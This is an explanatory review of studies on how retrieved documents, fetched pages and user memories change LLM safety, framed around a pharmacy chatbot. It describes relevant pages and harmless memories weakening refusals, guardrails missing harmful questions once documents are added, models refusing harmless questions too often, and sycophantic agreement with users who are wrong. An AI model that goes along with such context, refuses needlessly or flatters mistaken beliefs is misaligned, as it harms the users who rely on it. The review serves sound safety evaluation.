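These results seem to conflict with the large increases that An and colleagues found with harmless documents. The studies used different models and judges, but their definitions of a harmless document may also matter. An and colleagues asked whether a paragraph was unsafe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked whether the articles answered the question. A model could use an encyclopedia's neutral description of a fraud method to answer a harmful question, even if a guardrail wouldn't flag the description. Some of the documents that An and colleagues counted as harmless may therefore have contained information useful for a harmful answer.

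### Refusing or abstaining

A model that declines a harmful question only because its documents don't cover it can answer once someone adds the right document. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore had another model classify the reason given in each response that declined to answer.

Models generally declined for lack of information more often with on-topic articles than with none, and most often with random ones. In one example, Phi-4 received a question about a violent crime. Without documents, it called the request inappropriate and suggested where to find support. With random articles, mostly about gardening, it replied only that they didn't mention the subject. So part of the apparent safety with random articles came from models finding no relevant information in them.

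Sorting these responses is difficult. The model that did it agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time, and most disagreements were over responses that the annotators didn't consider refusals. Some of these first said that the documents lacked the information, then answered anyway.

The condition with the answer present is a better test of refusal, because the model has the information it needs to answer. All five models gave the requested information in at least 41% of cases. Ministral and Qwen also gave more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm in this condition. This is a particular concern for a pharmacy, because its leaflets describe overdoses.

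A model that is good at answering from harmless documents is not necessarily less safe with harmful ones. Phi-4 and Gemma did best on harmless questions when the answer was supplied, but both revealed a smaller amount of harmful information than Ministral and Qwen. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70 across the five models, although with so few models that could easily be chance.

### Web pages that argue against the request

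The other 2026 study with irrelevant documents used real web pages, including some written to prevent the harm in question. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, May 2026) introduced AgentReveal, a set of experiments that change how the model receives a page and what the page contains. The researchers matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 pages, looking for one page per request at each of five levels, from pages that oppose the harmful act to pages that provide exactly what the user wants.

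Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters took part. The prompt specified which page to fetch, so the model's skill at searching played no role. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 for a full refusal to 5 for full compliance. The average scores were:

| What happened before the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| The model fetched a relevant page when it received the request | 2.66 |
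| The prompt included the text of a relevant page | 2.47 |
| The model fetched a relevant page one turn earlier | 2.44 |
| The model fetched a page that opposed the harmful act | 2.25 |
| The model fetched an off-topic page | 1.72 |

The off-topic result shows that neither fetching a page nor the instructions for doing so raises the score much by itself. The result for opposing pages is the most surprising, and Nawal and colleagues call it the "Safe Source Paradox." In one case, a page about responding to an emergency was enough to make a model write the kind of threat the page was meant to help people handle.

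The reported 25% average rise with opposing pages is 0.45 divided by 1.80. A percentage increase means little on this scale, because the lowest score is 1 and the step from 1 to 2 isn't necessarily as serious as the step from 3 to 4. A simpler measure is the share of responses that scored at least 3, which rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% when the model fetched a relevant one.

The size of the paradox is also uncertain. For all four Qwen models tested, the difference between the average scores is larger than the upper end of the published confidence interval, and it is unclear why. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages differ by 0.93, while the interval runs from 0.33 to 0.77. Judging by the intervals, opposing pages reliably raised the score in five of the eight models.

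### Why a relevant page might weaken a refusal

Nawal and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that a page on the subject activates related knowledge that the model already has, whatever the page's attitude to it. The second is that a model that has already acted on a request by fetching a page becomes less likely to refuse it. For relevant pages, they summarize the rise in the score as

ΔH = α + βB + γs

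where α is the effect of the topic, and B is 1 if the model fetches the page in the same turn as the harmful request and 0 if it fetched the page earlier. The value s runs from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for one that provides what the user wants. The average scores give a β of 0.22 and a γ of 0.66. Since opposing pages raised the score by 0.45, α must be about 0.23. By this rough accounting, the topic and the timing of the fetch contribute about equally to the paradox.

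To test the first cause, they looked at where the harmful content came from in cases where an opposing page had raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-14B, 26 cases for one model and 28 for the other. GPT-4o gave the pages an average score of about 2 but the answers more than 4, so the models can't simply have copied the harm from the pages. The wording of the answers was usually closer to what the same model wrote without a page when its refusals were disabled, although only 25 cases were suitable for that comparison.

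They then rewrote the opposing pages to remove words about the harmful subject while keeping the warnings. They measured the probability that Qwen2.5-7B would begin its response with a word typical of a refusal. It was 83% without a page, 18% with the original page, 65% with the rewritten page and 77% with an off-topic page. The drop with the original page was expected because they had chosen requests for which the page raised the score. The recovery after the rewrite is stronger evidence and suggests that the page's subject mattered more than its warnings. The measure is crude because it counted "I" as a typical first word of a refusal, though many other responses can also begin with it. They tested only these two Qwen models.

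Evidence for the second cause comes from splitting the conversation, so that the model first fetched the page in response to a harmless instruction and received the harmful request a turn later. This lowered the average score in seven of the eight models. The extra turn alone could have helped by giving the model another chance to refuse, so Nawal and colleagues also tried adding a harmless exchange before the usual combined request. In six models, with pages that provided what the user wanted, the added exchange lowered the score by 0.10 and the early fetch lowered it by 0.29. The extra turn therefore explains only about a third of the improvement.

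Fetching the page first also improved average accuracy on harmless trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%, so a builder may not have to give up usefulness for safety. But a chatbot normally needs to see the question before it can search. In the pharmacy's simplest design, the software runs the search and adds the passages to the prompt, so the model never commits itself by fetching them. Relevant text would still affect the model, as the score of 2.47 for included pages shows. Researchers have found a similar effect when the added text is a memory about the user.

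### The two studies agree model by model

RAG-Safety-Bench found that on-topic text without the answer usually had little effect, while AgentReveal found that it raised harm on average. Much of the difference comes from the choice of models. Four of the eight models in AgentReveal belonged to the Qwen family, and opposing pages raised their average score by 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the other four.

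Three models appeared in both studies, and they behaved similarly in each. Their average scores in AgentReveal were:

| Model | No page | Opposing page | Page that discusses the subject but doesn't provide what the user wants | Off-topic page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | 3.62 | 2.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.42 | 1.36 |

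In both studies, only Qwen clearly became more willing to give a harmful answer when it had text on the subject, even if the text didn't supply one. Opposing pages hardly changed Gemma's score, and its harmful-answer rate in RAG-Safety-Bench was no higher with documents than without. Llama's small rise with opposing pages could be chance, and nearly half of its responses in AgentReveal were further attempts to use a tool instead of answers.

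Gemma's rise from 2.02 to 2.42 with pages that only discuss the subject fits less well. Differences in the kinds of request may explain this. AgentReveal includes writing tasks, such as producing misinformation, which a model can do with almost any page on the subject. RAG-Safety-Bench excludes writing tasks and consists of requests for particular information, so a model without the right article may have little to answer with. Its prompt also restricts the model to the documents, so the model can easily avoid answering by replying that they don't contain the answer.

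A builder can't tell how a model will behave with documents from how it behaves without them. Qwen was the third safest of the five models in RAG-Safety-Bench without documents, but the least safe when given either on-topic articles or articles that contained the answer. A pharmacy should test its chosen model with passages from its own corpus.

### Do stronger commercial models behave the same way?

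Most of the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested reacted much less to opposing pages. The average score rose by 0.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini and by 0.09 for GPT-4. It rose by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first three refused nearly every request without a page and still refused most with one.

These averages leave out requests to reproduce copyrighted text because the opposing pages for those requests discuss copyright enforcement, not the works themselves. On those requests, opposing pages lowered the scores of four of the six models by 1.75 to 3.38 points. Copyright accounts for a quarter of the benchmark's requests, so including it would probably erase or reverse the average rise in those four models. Leaving it out is reasonable for someone worried about dangerous instructions, but the paradox does not hold for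 every kind of request.

Small changes with opposing pages don't mean that a model is safe with every page. In an October follow-up, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave four commercial models links to pages that provide what the harmful request asks for. They recorded whether the model fetched the page and, if it did, whether its answer was harmful. With requests in English, the percentages were:

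| Model | Fetched the page | Harmful answers after fetching | Approximate share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 44.4 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2 | 21.4 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 73.5 | 29 |

The last column is the product of the first two. Haiku and Sonnet reached similar totals in different ways. Haiku usually declined to fetch the page but often gave a harmful answer when it did fetch it, while Sonnet fetched the page more readily and then refused more often. Measuring only one of these steps would give a misleading comparison. The main results don't include the same requests without a page, so we can't tell from the table how much of the harm came from retrieval. More than a quarter of the requests concerned copyright.

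The models fetched less often when the prompt contained no link and they had to choose a page themselves. Without a link, the four commercial models tried to fetch something for an average of 14.9% of the harmful requests in English. The average ranged from 23.9% to 57.9% in the six other languages tested.

Language also affected what happened after a model fetched a page. When the request was in Igbo, a Nigerian language, Haiku fetched the page 77.4% of the time and gave a harmful answer in 79.9% of those cases, or about 62% of all Igbo requests. Some of the small open models gave fewer harmful answers in less common languages, but often because they hadn't understood the request. In a separate check, Nawal and colleagues required four small models to answer in Chinese or Hindi and examined 200 responses that the judge had marked as not harmful. Only 40% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%,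 the model blamed the language or failed to produce a usable answer, so, as with Gemma-7B, some of the apparent caution was incompetence.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and even the October study tested commercial models from 2025. One reason is that sending harmful questions to commercial models would break the providers' terms of service and could get researchers banned, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser left those models out. They have asked researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results. Until someone does, the published evidence can't show whether newer safety training has removed the effect.

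### How far to trust the judges

All these rates depend on how a model classifies harmful content, and different models' classifications often disagree. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared the three guardrails in RAG-Safety-Bench using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, but below 0.5 between ShieldGemma and either of the other two.

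Overall, Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma each flagged between 14% and 20% of responses, but they differed much more on particular subjects. On cyberattacks, Llama Guard flagged 24.0% of responses, WildGuard 22.2% and ShieldGemma only 4.2%. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33.0%, about twice as many as Llama Guard. ShieldGemma's rules cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, which may explain why it missed nearly all the responses about fraud.

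The judges nevertheless agreed on the broad pattern across the four conditions. In AgentReveal, GPT-4o's scores also agreed with those of a human annotator (kappa 0.74) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (kappa 0.89). Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than the rates. An and colleagues used a single judge to get their 9.2% rate for Llama-3-8B. The rate could have been noticeably higher or lower with another judge, and it isn't comparable with a rate from RAG-Safety-Bench.

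### When retrieval makes a model refuse too much

Harmful retrieved passages can also cause the opposite error, making a model refuse a harmless question. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested this with questions on medicine, chemistry, law and other subjects. Each question came with three, five or seven passages in various mixtures of harmless and harmful text. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%.

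Llama rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, and it refused more often as the number of harmful ones increased. It refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law. The low refusal rate with harmless passages fits the results from An and colleagues, in which most models seldom declined harmless questions accompanied by ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs. Relevant text may not simply make models more compliant, since Llama seems to respond to harmful wording in the passages as well as to the user's request.

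The figure of 53.4% may include some abstentions, where a model followed its instructions by saying that the passages didn't contain the answer. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, and in some of the mixtures every passage was harmful, so the answer to the harmless question may have been missing. Maskey and colleagues counted both direct and indirect refusals, and their results don't separate the two.

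Their remedy is to adjust the model's internal activity while it writes. They average the activity of one layer over harmless questions that the model answered, do the same for harmless questions that it refused, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a vector v that points from refusing toward answering. For each token the model writes, they change the layer's activity h to

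h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the change. This cut Llama's refusals of harmless questions from 53.4% to 4.3% and Qwen's from 4.7% to zero.

The result is probably somewhat optimistic, because Maskey and colleagues chose the layer and the strength using part of the test set. A more serious concern is that pushing a model toward answering could also make it answer harmful questions. The researchers say the method preserves proper refusals, but their main results cover only harmless questions.

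A pharmacy chatbot can also endanger people by refusing too often. If a parent asks what to do after a child has swallowed several tablets, the search will return passages about overdoses. A chatbot that reacts to those passages instead of the question might refuse to help when the parent urgently needs to know whom to call.

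## Does knowing about the user make answers safer?

Knowing about the user can make answers safer when an ordinary question involves a risk specific to that person, but it can make them less safe when the request is harmful. If a pharmacy's chatbot is told that a user is pregnant, it can warn them about ibuprofen. If it is told that another user has chronic pain, it may become more likely to explain how to get codeine without a prescription. Most studies test only one of these situations, so their results can seem to contradict each other.

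### What a generic safety rating misses

In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions about health and money that anyone might ask. Health and finance professionals wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and little support. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a client whose profile o3 could see.

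The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. For clients with low vulnerability they scored 5 to 6, so the generic rating was about right or slightly harsh. Only the judge saw the profiles, so these scores don't show how well a model would use the information.

To test that, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. For the most vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. It made no significant difference whether they added the facts that professionals considered most relevant or the ones that users said they would be most likely to mention. For health questions, the two lists shared an average of 4.5 facts out of five.

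The remaining gap may exist because the judge saw up to 14 facts about each client while the model saw five at most, rather than because models are bad at using personal facts. The researchers also didn't check the judge's ratings against human experts' ratings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Real health conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found a similar gap in real use. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, 15,555 of them about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers on the same 7-point scale, and a conversation counted as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or lower. Between 20.6% and 26.3% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country.

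In 5,657 cases, the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier conversation. A model collected these facts into a profile, and Gemini scored the same answers again with the profile in view. The percentages were:

| Country | High-risk without the profile | High-risk with the profile | Share of "low-risk" conversations that became high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 29.3 | 44.4 | 25.2 |
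| Brazil | 26.1 | 42.7 | 26.0 |
| Nigeria | 38.3 | 51.8 | 26.1 |
| Pakistan | 36.5 | 51.1 | 26.3 |

The profile seldom made an answer look safer. Only 5.6% to 9.9% of the conversations first counted as high-risk became low-risk. The high-risk share rose most for advice on fitness and lifestyle, by 26 to 30 percentage points.

The most serious failures were of two kinds. In the first, ChatGPT gave ordinary advice that was dangerous for someone with a particular condition. For example, it recommended heavy lifting to a user in India who wanted to tone their muscles. The answer's score fell from 6 to 1 once the judge knew that the user had had surgery on the small intestine and risked a hernia. In the second, ChatGPT gave a supportive reply that could harm someone with a history of trauma or acute distress. For example, it advised a user in Brazil on becoming closer to a relative. That score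 fell from 7 to 1 because the user had earlier described being abused by the relative as a child.

In the second round, the judge could also subtract a point if the user was highly vulnerable, which alone could have lowered the scores. But the judge separately rated how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how well the answer guarded against it, using the same scales in both rounds. All three ratings got worse with the profile, so the profile itself seems to have changed how the judge assessed the answers. No doctors rated the answers. The participants were crowdworkers, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general.

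ChatGPT's answers were the same in both rounds, so the study doesn't test whether a profile would have improved them. In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually mentioned the relevant fact in the same conversation or an earlier one. They argue that ChatGPT used such facts to adapt its tone and content but not to add warnings or refer people to a doctor. However, ChatGPT may not have had access to every earlier conversation, so some of these failures may have come from missing information.

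Newer versions of ChatGPT didn't reliably do better. When the scoring left out user profiles, the high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, but few of the conversations used that model. People may have asked the newer models different questions, although the rise remained after adjusting for country and type of question.

### What models do with the facts

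*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reports that models give safer answers when they are given the user's circumstances. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios on subjects such as health, money and relationships. In one, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Six models answered with and without a profile of up to ten facts, including the user's age, emotional state and any history of self-harm.

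With the profile, the average score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. Part of this gain was automatic, because one of the three ratings behind the score is how well the answer fits the user, and a model without the profile can hardly do well on that. The other two ratings, for sensitivity to risk and for empathy, are closer to what a chatbot builder would mean by safety.

A system that has no profile can ask the user for the facts it needs. Wu and colleagues built one called RAISE, which works out in advance which facts to ask for first for different kinds of question. When a user writes, it looks up the order for a similar question and asks for one fact at a time until a separate component determines that it has enough information. This raised safety scores by up to 31.6% over the same models without it, and took an average of 2.7 questions per user. A pharmacy might need to ask only "Are you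 pregnant, or could you be?", and the answer would be more current than a stored record.

Models rarely ask such questions unprompted. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, tested eight models that can read images, including GPT-5, on 5,181 scenarios. Each scenario combined a photograph and a question with a profile that made ordinary advice risky. One photograph shows baklava, and a reasonable suggestion about eating it could harm someone with a nut allergy. The models answered directly 86% to 99% of the time instead of asking for more information.

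Without the profile, no model averaged more than 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any of the 12 subject areas. With it, all of them improved substantially. As with PENGUIN, answers score higher on one of the ratings if they are tailored to the user. The mood of the photograph affected the models' caution more than the mood of the text did, so a cheerful picture could make them respond less cautiously to a worrying message.

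Giving a model the user's profile doesn't guarantee a safe answer. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) put the profile in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on safety for the particular user, with only 32.2 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 20.5 and GPT-4o mini 4.1. GPT-4o mini also had the highest helpfulness score, 94.6, so it seems to have helped with almost every request, whatever the user's profile contained. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

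### When a harmless memory excuses a harmful request

The studies above mostly concern people who want advice for ordinary reasons. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user with a harmless history makes a harmful request. Its benchmark, PS-Bench, uses ten users from LoCoMo, a set of long conversations about everyday subjects such as hobbies, work and future plans. For each harmful request, a memory system retrieved three memories and added them to the prompt.

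They combined five models with five memory systems. The harmful-answer rates, in percent, were:

| Model | No memories | With memories, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5–29.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1 | 26.8–29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9–24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0–22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4–30.9 |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations. Both conditions used the same prompt describing the model as a personal assistant, so that description can't explain the difference. GPT-4o's rate for medical requests rose from 8.0% to between 15.4% and 20.1%, which matters for a pharmacy. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate for requests about self-harm rose from 1.0% to between 20.4% and 39.8%.

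The rate also depended on the memory system. With four of the five models, it was lowest with Mem0, which Guo and colleagues say stores more abstract memories than the others. But with GPT-4o, a system that keeps detailed memories had a lower rate than Mem0, so storing less detail doesn't reliably make a system safer.

They call the underlying problem intent legitimation. The model uses true and harmless facts about the user to infer a harmless reason for the request, then answers as if that reason were real. In their example, an assistant without memories refuses a harmful request from a user called Audrey, but one that has retrieved memories of her hiking trips interprets the request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

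To see which memories cause this, they added conversations about a single theme, such as depression, illness or money trouble, to some users' histories. They then repeated the same harmful requests to GPT-4o with one memory system. The harmful-answer rate rose mainly when the theme matched the subject of the request, and otherwise stayed about the same or fell, so more memory alone doesn't explain the effect. Similarly, retrieved text weakened some models' refusals when it was about the subject of the request, but not when it was unrelated.

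Requests that sounded like the user were even more dangerous. The researchers had a model rewrite harmful requests to fit each user's life, without the elaborate wording people use to trick models. Qwen3-235B handled these about as safely as the original requests when it had no memories of the user, but its harmful-answer rate rose sharply when it did. The rise was largest for Deborah, who had lost family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and smallest for Evan, who mostly talked about his daily routine.

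### Evidence from inside a model, and a remedy

Guo and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of Qwen3-8B on a set of plainly harmful requests and a set of ordinary ones, and found a direction in that activity that separated the two. Harmful requests from PS-Bench fell near the harmful end. When the prompt also contained the user's memories, the same requests moved toward the harmless end, which suggests that the model represented them as less harmful.

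This fits the idea of intent legitimation but doesn't prove it. Any harmless text might move a prompt in that direction, because more of the prompt is then harmless. Comparing memories that match the request with memories that don't would be a stronger test.

Their remedy leaves the memories in place. Before answering, the system identifies any that might make the request seem acceptable. It then adds a short reminder not to use personal information to justify, soften or normalize an unsafe request. They tested it on GPT-4o mini with three memory systems:

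| Memory system | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) | LoCoMo score before | LoCoMo score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7 | 19.6 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5 | 19.4 | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7 | 24.1 | 30.0 | 24.4 |

The reminder cut harmful answers by about 27% on average. The LoCoMo score, which measures recall of past conversations, hardly changed for MemOS and MemU but fell by nearly a fifth for A-Mem, which also had the smallest gain in safety.

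With the reminder, GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers less often when using MemOS or MemU than the 23.1% it had with no memories. The reminder must therefore do more than cancel the effect of the memories, and probably makes the model more cautious in general. This makes its success weaker evidence for intent legitimation as the main cause of the harm than Guo and colleagues suggest. They could have separated the two effects by giving the same reminder to a model without memories. Memories had also reduced safety least in GPT-4o mini, so the reminder still needs testing on models they affected more, such as DeepSeek-V3.2.

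### Agreeing with the user too readily

Memories can also lead a model to agree with a user who is wrong, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, created conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or right and wrong. They then asked a model a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Their measure covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without any history, and gives the share on which it switched to the user's mistaken answer. For GPT-5.2, the percentages were:

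| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question again, with no history | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |

The full conversation did much less damage than a few memories extracted from it. For the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 memories, or about 47 tokens. A record this short can keep what the user believed and omit the assistant's objections. In a version where the assistant openly disagreed with the user, Mem0's rate on moral questions was 42.1%, almost the same as the 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user. When the user accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%.

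This could easily happen at the pharmacy. Suppose the chatbot corrects the customer who thinks ibuprofen is fine until week 30 of pregnancy. A memory system might store her mistaken belief without the correction, and the chatbot would retrieve it when she asks about back pain weeks later. The effect on GPT-5.2 was only 2 or 3 percentage points for science and medicine, but even a few such errors could be serious in a pharmacy.

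When the user had been right and the model had at first been wrong, memories of the user's beliefs led the model to the right answer in 72% to 87% of cases on moral questions and about 40% on science and medicine. Simply telling the model to ignore what users believe would therefore lose this benefit. Bensal and colleagues instead changed the memory system to include the assistant's side of the conversation or a summary of the whole exchange. Both changes substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

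Those conversations were artificial, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with real ones. The researchers had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models a profile based on each student's messages. The models answered ten questions like "Was I wrong?", adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be at fault. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

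With the profile, the rate of sycophantic answers rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 30%. It rose by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The students' actual conversations raised the rate by only 12 points for Gemini, 2 for Claude and 4 for GPT-4.1 mini. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have mattered more than the facts. If so, a developer could reduce sycophancy by rewording the prompt, without deleting any memories.

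Other tests from 2026 also suggest that memory is part of the problem. In *PersistBench* (2026), models went along with stored beliefs in more than 90% of cases on average, most often when the beliefs were about money, and turning memory off reduced this substantially. Hu and colleagues also tested whether models would confirm memories that didn't exist. For example, a customer might write to the pharmacy's chatbot, "As I told you, my doctor said ibuprofen was fine." If the chatbot has no record of this, it shouldn't agree that she told it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a system can decide when to use a memory, update it or leave it out.

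### Clearer explanations with more unsupported claims

Personalization can introduce errors even when it changes only how the system explains something. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied summaries of medical research for people without medical training. Fifty participants each read expert-written summaries of three studies. For three other studies, they asked a chatbot questions, and GPT-5.2 then wrote a summary based on their questions.

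The participants understood the personalized summaries better, with an average comprehension score of 9.83 compared with 9.03 for the expert summaries. Of the 50 participants, 27 did better with the personalized summaries and 13 did worse. Participants also rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, especially for explaining unfamiliar ideas. But everyone read the expert summaries first, and the personalized ones differed in length and style and came after a conversation about the study. So the improvement may not have come from personalization itself.

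In a separate test, Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries with and without information about the reader. GPT-5.2 served as the judge. It measured faithfulness, the share of claims about the study that the original abstract supported, and factuality, the share of added explanations that it could verify from five extracts of medical papers. The results with a structured profile were:

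| Model | Faithfulness, plain → personalized (%) | Factuality, plain → personalized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.2 → 94.0 | 67.1 → 51.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6 → 95.2 | 64.2 → 50.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 96.4 → 93.5 | 60.6 → 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.3 → 93.8 | 62.8 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.9 → 86.5 | 59.6 → 45.6 |

Both measures fell for every model, and also with the five other ways of personalizing that were tested. Explanations that lowered the factuality score may still be true, because five extracts can't cover everything. But a summary that explains more to suit its reader contains more claims that the original study can't support.

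Some personalized summaries also reinforced biases about particular groups. This happened in 6.5% of the summaries from Qwen3 4B when the profile was a first-person life story, and in none of those from GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

Readers may not notice such problems. In the study with participants, people's quality ratings had no clear relationship with how much they understood. A pharmacy that tailors its explanations should therefore check the added sentences against its leaflets rather than rely on customer satisfaction.

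### How the same fact can help and harm

A personal fact gives the model a reason to read a message differently. It can reveal a danger in a question that looks harmless, or supply an innocent explanation for a request that looks dangerous. For a pharmacy, the same facts might work in both ways:

| Fact about the user | Ordinary question that needs more care | Harmful request that the fact might excuse |
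|---|---|---|
| Has chronic back pain and takes codeine | "Can I take something for my cold as well?" | Getting more codeine than the doctor prescribed |
| Has had an eating disorder | "Which laxative works fastest?" | Hiding weight loss from a doctor |
| Cares for an elderly parent | "Can she take this with her heart tablets?" | Secretly sedating the parent |

PENGUIN mostly resembles the middle column and PS-Bench the last one. A system could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on the other, so a builder needs to run both kinds of test with the same model and profiles.

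The two effects also suggest that personal facts should be allowed to make the chatbot more cautious but not less. The reminder from Guo and colleagues helps with this, because it is an instruction not to use memories to excuse a request, and the model can still use them to spot a danger. Under this rule, the pharmacy's chatbot could still mention the pregnancy when it warns against ibuprofen, but it could not treat a customer's chronic pain as a reason to help with a forged prescription.

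The rule needs some exceptions. A pharmacist who has logged in to a staff account may have good reason to ask about lethal doses, and a chatbot that ignored this would be less useful. Extra caution can also do harm when the profile is out of date. For example, a customer who has already given birth might go without pain relief because of a pregnancy warning.

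## Can filters and retrieved safety rules prevent harmful answers?

Filters and retrieved safety rules can stop most plainly harmful answers, but they let some through and often block harmless questions. General-purpose filters also miss most risks specific to a field such as finance.

A safeguard can act at five points between the user's question and the answer. For the pharmacy, they are:

| Where it acts | Example of what it can catch | What it misses |
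|---|---|---|
| The question | A request for help faking symptoms to get codeine | Harm that the rewriter, the documents or the model adds later |
| The search query | "How to get codeine without a prescription", which the rewriter made from a vague message | Harmful details that the model can give without a search |
| The retrieved passages | A web page on forging prescriptions | Harmful uses of a harmless passage |
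| The prompt | A harmful request together with a passage that helps to answer it | Whatever the model adds as it writes |
| The answer | Instructions for forging a prescription | Advice that is dangerous only for this user, unless the check also has her record |

Many systems combine several safeguards. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an academic policy chatbot that rejects prohibited questions before it searches, restricts the model through its prompt, and then checks the draft answer. Strict checks often rejected legitimate questions for containing a trigger word. The chatbot now responds to such questions by suggesting a similar one that it can answer from its documents.

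### When the guardrail reads the documents too

Most guardrails are language models, so retrieved documents can influence them too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open models prompted to act as guardrails. Each model judged 6,795 harmful questions twice, once alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia documents added.

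The documents changed an average of 10.9% of the judgments. In 72% of these changes, the guardrail had flagged the question without the documents but passed it with them. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its judgments. About 90% of those changes were for the worse, so it missed about 19 more of every 100 harmful questions.

The guardrails also judged about 54,000 answers from eight models, and adding the documents changed 8.4% of those judgments. She and colleagues checked 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% made the judgment worse. The smaller OpenAI model was the second most stable guardrail on questions but the least stable on answers, so builders should test a guardrail on questions and answers separately.

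A single document was enough to cause most of the changes. Random documents caused them too, and Llama Guard 4 changed its judgments more often with random documents than with relevant ones. By contrast, unrelated text seldom made the models that write the answers more harmful.

The documents also changed about 14% of judgments on 1,569 harmless questions worded to look dangerous, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. The explanation for both results may be that encyclopedia text makes the whole input look more harmless, so the guardrail flags fewer questions, whether harmful or not. A builder who adds documents and sees fewer false alarms could easily conclude that the guardrail has improved, even though it also misses more harmful questions.

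Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced changes in most cases. But for four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the remaining changes on questions was for the worse. Having the larger OpenAI model reason for longer reduced its rate of changes by only about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers.

A simpler solution is to leave the documents out of the harm check, which can judge the question alone and then the question and answer together. The pharmacy should therefore run this check separately from the groundedness check, which needs the documents.

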